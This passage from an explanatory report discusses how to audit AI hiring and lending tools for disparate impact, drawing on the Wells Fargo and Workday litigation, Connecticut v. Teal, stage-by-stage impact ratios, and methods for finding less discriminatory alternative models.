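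The pymetrics system made an applicant's outcomes correlated across jobs because the company reused each applicant's game results for any application in the next 330 days. Forty-two of its models served positions at more than one employer, so an applicant to two companies could get an identical score from both. Among people who applied to four positions, 10 percent got no recommendation, compared with the roughly 3 percent expected if the decisions were independent and each had the average rejection rate of about 42 percent.

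By contrast, in the experiment with 83,000 fictitious applications to large American companies, the share of candidates rejected everywhere was close to what it would be if each company decided independently. The researchers think the difference may come from having a single vendor assess everyone.

The average pymetrics applicant applied only 1.24 times, so repeat applications probably have a modest effect on the pooled figures. They should matter even less within one position, where few people apply twice. But some of the 82 flagged positions share applicants or models, so they are not independent findings. An auditor can handle repeat applications by keeping only each person's first one, or by clustering standard errors by applicant.

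### Models that change during the audit

A yearly audit can also combine decisions by different versions of a model. Suppose the version in use from January to June recommends half of the men and half of the women. The vendor retrains it in July, and the new version recommends half of the men but only 35 percent of the women. If equal numbers of women apply in each half of the year, the annual rate for women is 42.5 percent and the impact ratio is 0.85. The model passes the audit, although the version in use since July has a ratio of 0.70.

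The auditor should treat each version of the AI system as a separate job and measure the gap within it before combining results. This requires the company to record which version made each decision. Separating the versions also leaves fewer applicants in each measurement, so if a vendor retrains the system every week, there could be too few to detect a gap within any version.

With software, unlike with human managers, an auditor can get a large sample for a single model by running the current version on everyone who applied during the year. Bommasani and colleagues did something similar by having pymetrics score 1,000 randomly chosen applicants with 495 of its models. They got results for only 939 of the applicants because the company had changed its infrastructure over the years. A company that expects a lawsuit about an old version needs to keep that version working and save the inputs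 it used.

Checking more often than once a year would catch a bad update sooner, but it brings back the problem of multiple tests. A company that runs a separate test at the 5 percent level every month has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if its model never treats men and women differently. It could set a stricter significance level for each monthly test, or respond to a significant result by testing the same version again on new applicants.

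## Showing that the system caused the gap

A gap too large to attribute to chance may come from the software, the company's other rules, or the people who make the final decisions. A plaintiff who blames the software therefore needs more evidence than a regression on those decisions.

### The Wells Fargo mortgage case

Eight Black and Latino applicants lacked that evidence in *In re Wells Fargo Mortgage Discrimination Litigation*, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided on August 5, 2025. They claimed that Wells Fargo's underwriting system had a disparate impact on minority applicants for home loans, and asked to sue on behalf of at least 119,100 people. To do so, they had to show that their claims shared a question whose answer would help decide all of them at once.

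Their expert, Amanda Kurzendoerfer, ran a logistic regression that controlled for key underwriting factors and found that white applicants still had a significantly higher approval rate. The bank's expert, Marsha Courchane, largely accepted the analysis and the disparity, testifying that "you will almost always find an underwriting disparity, on average, for minorities." But she argued that the regression could not show why the bank had turned anyone down. She said someone would have to read at least a sample of the loan files to find out, and check whether the applicants were really alike.

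The plaintiffs blamed what they called the "CORE/ECS underwriting system." According to the bank's declarations, whose facts the plaintiffs did not dispute, this consisted of several tools:

- CORE guides an application through the process and displays information, but makes no lending decisions.
- The Risk Engine applies the bank's rules, such as a minimum credit score of 700 for one type of loan. Its largest component assigned each application to a credit risk class and contained 14,000 rules and more than 1,300 data attributes.
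- ECS, short for Enhanced Credit Score, is a pair of models that estimate default risk from credit bureau data and other inputs.

Human underwriters saw some of these results and made the final decision. The ECS models were not AI. The bank described each as a simple scorecard whose logic fits on two or three sheets of paper, so a person could calculate a score by hand.

Judge James Donato refused to certify the class. Under *Inclusive Communities*, plaintiffs need evidence of "robust causality," meaning that the challenged policy, and not some other factor or policy, produced the disparity. Donato found no class-wide evidence of this. The plaintiffs had shown that every application went through the system and that a gap existed at the end, but they had no evidence connecting the two.

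The plaintiffs said the bank had identified three ECS inputs that might stand in for race: major credit problems, the average age of an applicant's accounts and recent credit inquiries. Donato answered that they, not the bank, had to prove the cause. The 14,000 rules also counted against them, because they created so many possible reasons for a denial that there was no obvious common answer to why each applicant was turned down. His ruling decided only whether they could sue as a group and left their individual claims to go to trial.

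The regression may even have been evidence that the scorecards did not cause the gap. If its controls included the facts that the scorecards use, any remaining gap came from other rules or from the underwriters. The plaintiffs had also limited their main classes to people the bank denied after an automated system had approved them. In some cases that system was ECS, so its score is unlikely to explain those denials.

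Better evidence seems to have been available. An expert with the application data could have recalculated every ECS score without the three suspect inputs and counted how many minority applicants moved to a better risk class. The expert could then have estimated how much a better class helps by comparing approval rates for similar applicants in neighboring classes. The file review that Courchane wanted could not replace this analysis, for the reason given in the bankruptcy rule example.

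### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and got none. He sued the company in February 2023, and four other applicants over 40 later joined him. Federal judge Rita Lin allowed a disparate impact claim to proceed but rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate.

On May 16, 2025, in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Judge Lin provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over pursue the age claim together. They must eventually identify a specific practice, show a significant disparity and prove that the practice caused the disparity. Workday argued that its features could affect applicants differently at each employer. Lin replied that common evidence can show how far employers' preferences, rather than Workday's algorithms, drive any disparity.

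She also reasoned that Workday is not liable when its software only applies criteria that an employer chose, because the software is then no different from a spreadsheet that the employer sorts. A fast rejection is therefore limited evidence against Workday. Mobley received one at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, according to PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit*. A recruiter probably did not read his application in that hour, but an employer's own automatic rule, such as a required license, could have rejected him just as quickly as Workday's AI.

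Lin's ruling is compatible with Donato's because she applied a much more lenient standard. She was deciding only whether to notify other applicants about the suit, and plausible allegations were enough for that. The Workday plaintiffs now face the stricter class-action test that the Wells Fargo plaintiffs failed. They asked Lin to certify a class action on September 14, 2026, according to Black Information Network's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. They allege that the tools disproportionately harm Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They also allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce old biases. Workday denies this and says its tools evaluate qualifications and its customers control who gets rejected.

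Workday filed its opposition on November 10, along with a motion to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday mainly argues that the plaintiffs are challenging three different features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits an opening, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters to reconsider. Workday says that two companies built these features using different data, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them.

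Workday also claims that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation and did not analyze age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages. It says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the people who joined the age claim. Lin has not ruled on any of this and will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

If Workday is right about the expert, the plaintiffs have the same weakness as those in the Wells Fargo case. The argument about three features is less damaging because an expert could measure each feature separately. The plaintiffs would then probably need three narrower classes, each limited to applicants whom that feature had scored or searched.

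Workday also argues that the plaintiffs' declarations report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature and at the nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features do no harm, because people who join a lawsuit about rejections will mostly report rejections, whatever software the employer used.

A better comparison would follow the gap between age groups over time. Suppose an employer interviewed 20 percent of younger applicants and 18 percent of older ones before it turned on a feature, and 20 and 14 percent afterward. The gap grew by 4 percentage points, from 2 to 6. If it grew by 1 point over the same period at similar employers that left the feature off, the feature's estimated effect is 4 − 1 = 3 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that the gap would have changed equally at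 both kinds of employer without the feature, which may be false if employers turn the feature on when they get unusually many applications. The method also requires applicants' ages, or a substitute such as graduation year, which Lin's order suggested for finding the people to notify.

### What the law says about components

The leading case on the individual parts of a selection process is *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Connecticut required employees who wanted to become welfare supervisors to pass a written test. Of the 48 Black candidates, 26 passed (54 percent), compared with 206 of the 259 white candidates (80 percent). The state then favored Black candidates among those who had passed. It promoted 11 Black and 35 white candidates, or 23 percent of the Black candidates who had taken the test and 14 percent of the white ones.

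The state argued that this final result, its "bottom line," answered any complaint about the test. The Supreme Court disagreed, five to four, reasoning that Title VII protects each person's opportunity to compete and that the Black employees who failed the test had lost theirs. The dissenters objected that disparate impact is a claim about groups, and that Black candidates as a group had done better than white ones.

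Under *Teal*, an employer whose screening tool disproportionately rejects women can't excuse it by having recruiters favor the women who remain. It is less clear whether a plaintiff could use *Teal* to challenge a single input in a model whose overall results are even, because the test in *Teal* eliminated people by itself.

In 1991, Congress made an exception for elements that cannot be separated for analysis. The law's supporters gave the example of the height and weight requirements in *Dothard*, which together served as one measure of strength. Under the same law, an employer doesn't have to justify a practice if it proves that the practice did not cause the disparity.

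The exception appears only in Title VII. The Wells Fargo plaintiffs called the bank's tools "inseparable," but they sued under housing and credit statutes that have no such exception. The age discrimination statute also lacks one, and in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) the Supreme Court held that the 1991 changes do not apply to it. The Workday plaintiffs can invoke the exception for their race and sex claims, but Workday's features do not look inseparable, because a customer can turn them on and off separately.

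### Measuring the gap at each stage

An employer that keeps records of who passed each stage can find out where a gap arises. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job that requires a license. The employer checks licenses, software recommends some of those who remain, and recruiters choose among the people recommended:

| Stage | Men who pass | Women who pass | Women's rate / men's rate |
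|---|---|---|---|
| License check | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 720 of 1,000 (72%) | 0.90 |
| Software | 400 of 800 (50%) | 252 of 720 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters | 100 of 400 (25%) | 63 of 252 (25%) | 1.00 |
| Whole process | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 0.63 |

The ratios multiply:

overall ratio = 0.90 × 0.70 × 1.00 = 0.63

Most of the disparity therefore arises at the software stage. If the software had recommended men and women at the same rate and nothing else had changed, the overall ratio would have been 0.90. The same arithmetic applies to *Teal*, where the ratio of Black to white rates was 0.68 on the test and about 2.5 in the later selection, which multiply to an overall ratio of 1.7.

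A ratio of 1 at the last stage doesn't prove that the recruiters were fair. If the software held women to a stricter standard, the 252 women who got through are probably better qualified, on average, than the 400 men. Unbiased recruiters would then have hired more than a quarter of them. The auditor needs information about the remaining candidates' qualifications to tell whether the recruiters were fair. The auditor should also count people who withdrew separately from those the employer rejected.

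The software can also influence the later stages. Recruiters who see that one candidate scored 92 and another 71 may never look closely at the second. Controlling for the score isolates what the recruiters added to the gap, but it doesn't show what they would have done without seeing the scores. The employer could find out by hiding the scores from a random half of its recruiters. If men are 8 percentage points more likely than women to get an interview when recruiters see the scores and 3 points more likely when they don't, showing the scores adds 5 points to the gap. The same experiment with underwriters would have helped answer the question in the Wells Fargo case.

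### Scoring the same applicants again

After finding that the software stage produces a gap, an auditor needs to find out which part of the software causes it. The auditor can remove an input, replace the target or move the cut-off, then score the same applicants again. Because the applicants don't change, differences in their qualifications can't explain a difference between the two sets of results. Auditors can't run this test on a hiring manager, because nobody can rerun last year's decisions with one consideration removed.

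Suppose the tool in the example uses both a field for career breaks and the dates of each job. The developer retrains it without one or both of these inputs and scores the same 800 men and 720 women. Each version recommends 652 people, so a more generous cut-off can't account for the changes:

| Version | Men recommended | Women recommended | Impact ratio | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
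| In use | 400 | 252 | 0.70 | 78% |
| Without the career-break field | 390 | 262 | 0.75 | 78% |
| Without job dates | 395 | 257 | 0.72 | 78% |
| Without either | 360 | 292 | 0.90 | 77% |

Removing either input alone makes little difference because the other substitutes for it, as Gillis warned. Removing both raises the ratio by 0.20. An expert who tested the inputs only one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters much.

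If recruiters still hired a quarter of the people recommended, 90 men and 73 women would get jobs under the last version, and the overall ratio would rise from 0.63 to 0.81. That assumption needs checking, since recruiters may respond differently to a different group of candidates.

This kind of test also bears on the Title VII exception. The example suggests that analyzing each of a model's inputs alone gives the wrong answer when their separate effects add up to much less than their joint effect. A court then has good reason to treat the inputs as one practice, even if the company argues that they must be separable because an expert can remove them one by one.

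Instead of retraining the model, the auditor can leave it unchanged and enter "no career break" for everyone. This shows how the model in use treats that field, so it is better evidence of what caused last year's gap. But it can create impossible applicants, such as a person with no career break whose job dates show two years without work. The model was not trained on such cases, so its scores for them may mean little.

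Retraining the model shows more accurately what the company could have used instead, but it adds noise. Many training programs start from random numbers, so training twice on the same data can produce slightly different models. The developer should first retrain the existing version several times without changing anything. If the impact ratio varies between 0.67 and 0.73 across these runs, the rise to 0.72 after removing job dates is not evidence of an effect, but the rise to 0.90 still is.

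### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

The version without either input is also a candidate for a less discriminatory alternative, because it narrows the gap and loses only one percentage point of accuracy. An employer relying on the Justice Department's 2026 opinion would still argue that this version does not serve the employer's purpose well enough, because 77 percent accuracy is not equal to 78 percent. The plaintiff might answer that the difference could be due to chance. If the figures come from 1,000 past employees, each has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, although comparing both versions on the same employees gives a more precise estimate of the difference.

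The developer can run this comparison easily, but the plaintiff has to prove that the alternative exists. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) describes how someone rejected by a tool that reads résumés and video interviews could fail to prove this. Training a comparable model takes more computing power than the plaintiff can afford. The developer refuses to share its training data or the model, calling them trade secrets, and the judge agrees. Older methods can prove that a better model exists without this access, but they work only for a few categories of input, not for free text or video.

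Cen and colleagues propose a way to prove that an alternative exists without building it. For any given gap between groups, a model of a given size has a minimum achievable prediction error. Plotting that minimum against the gap produces a curve called the Pareto frontier. If the disputed model lies above the curve, another model could predict as well with a smaller gap, but if it lies on the curve, narrowing the gap would reduce accuracy.

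They measure the gap as a difference in selection rates and the error by a standard formula called cross-entropy loss:

loss = −log(probability the model gave to what actually happened)

A model that gave a person's actual outcome a 60 percent chance has a loss of 0.5 for that person, and one that gave it 10 percent has a loss of 2.3. The analyst averages the loss over everyone in the test data.

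Tracing the frontier directly would mean training many large models, which costs more than building one alternative. The researchers instead derived a formula for how the frontier shifts as models get larger and train on more data. The plaintiff's expert trains as few as seven small models, fits the formula to them and extrapolates to the size of the disputed model. The expert needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the disputed model's size and the amount of data used to train it, but doesn't need the model itself.

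The method greatly reduces what a plaintiff has to ask for, but the company still has to provide everything except the test data. The test data must also show which group each person belongs to. If Workday is right that the records in its case contain no ages, the expert couldn't measure the age gap in either the existing system or an alternative.

The extrapolation also needs testing on real cases. Cen and colleagues used synthetic data in their experiments, and although the formula held up when they violated some of its assumptions, hiring records may be messier. The formula gives an upper bound on the lowest achievable error, so a model well above the estimated curve probably has a better alternative, but a model below it might have one too.

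Another objection is that the Title VII test is whether the employer refused to adopt an alternative, and an employer can adopt only an actual model, not a point on an estimated curve. The estimate may be most useful earlier in the case, to persuade a judge to make the developer search for an alternative or to give the plaintiff's expert access. The estimate also doesn't help when the target is biased. If managers underrated women, a model that corrects for this will look less accurate when measured against their ratings, so a real improvement could appear to fall short of the frontier.

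Anyone who compares hundreds of versions will also find some that have a small gap only by luck, so they should choose a version using one set of applicants and measure its gap and accuracy on another.

An employer that adopts such a model faces some legal risk. Title VII forbids adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex, so the alternative has to apply the same formula and cut-off to everyone, as all four versions in the example do. After *Ricci*, a rejected man might sue if the employer discarded this year's scores because too few women had passed. But the Court also said in *Ricci* that employers may consider, before they give a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race. The safest time to search for an alternative is therefore before the model scores any applicants, when the developer already has the data and can easily compare versions.
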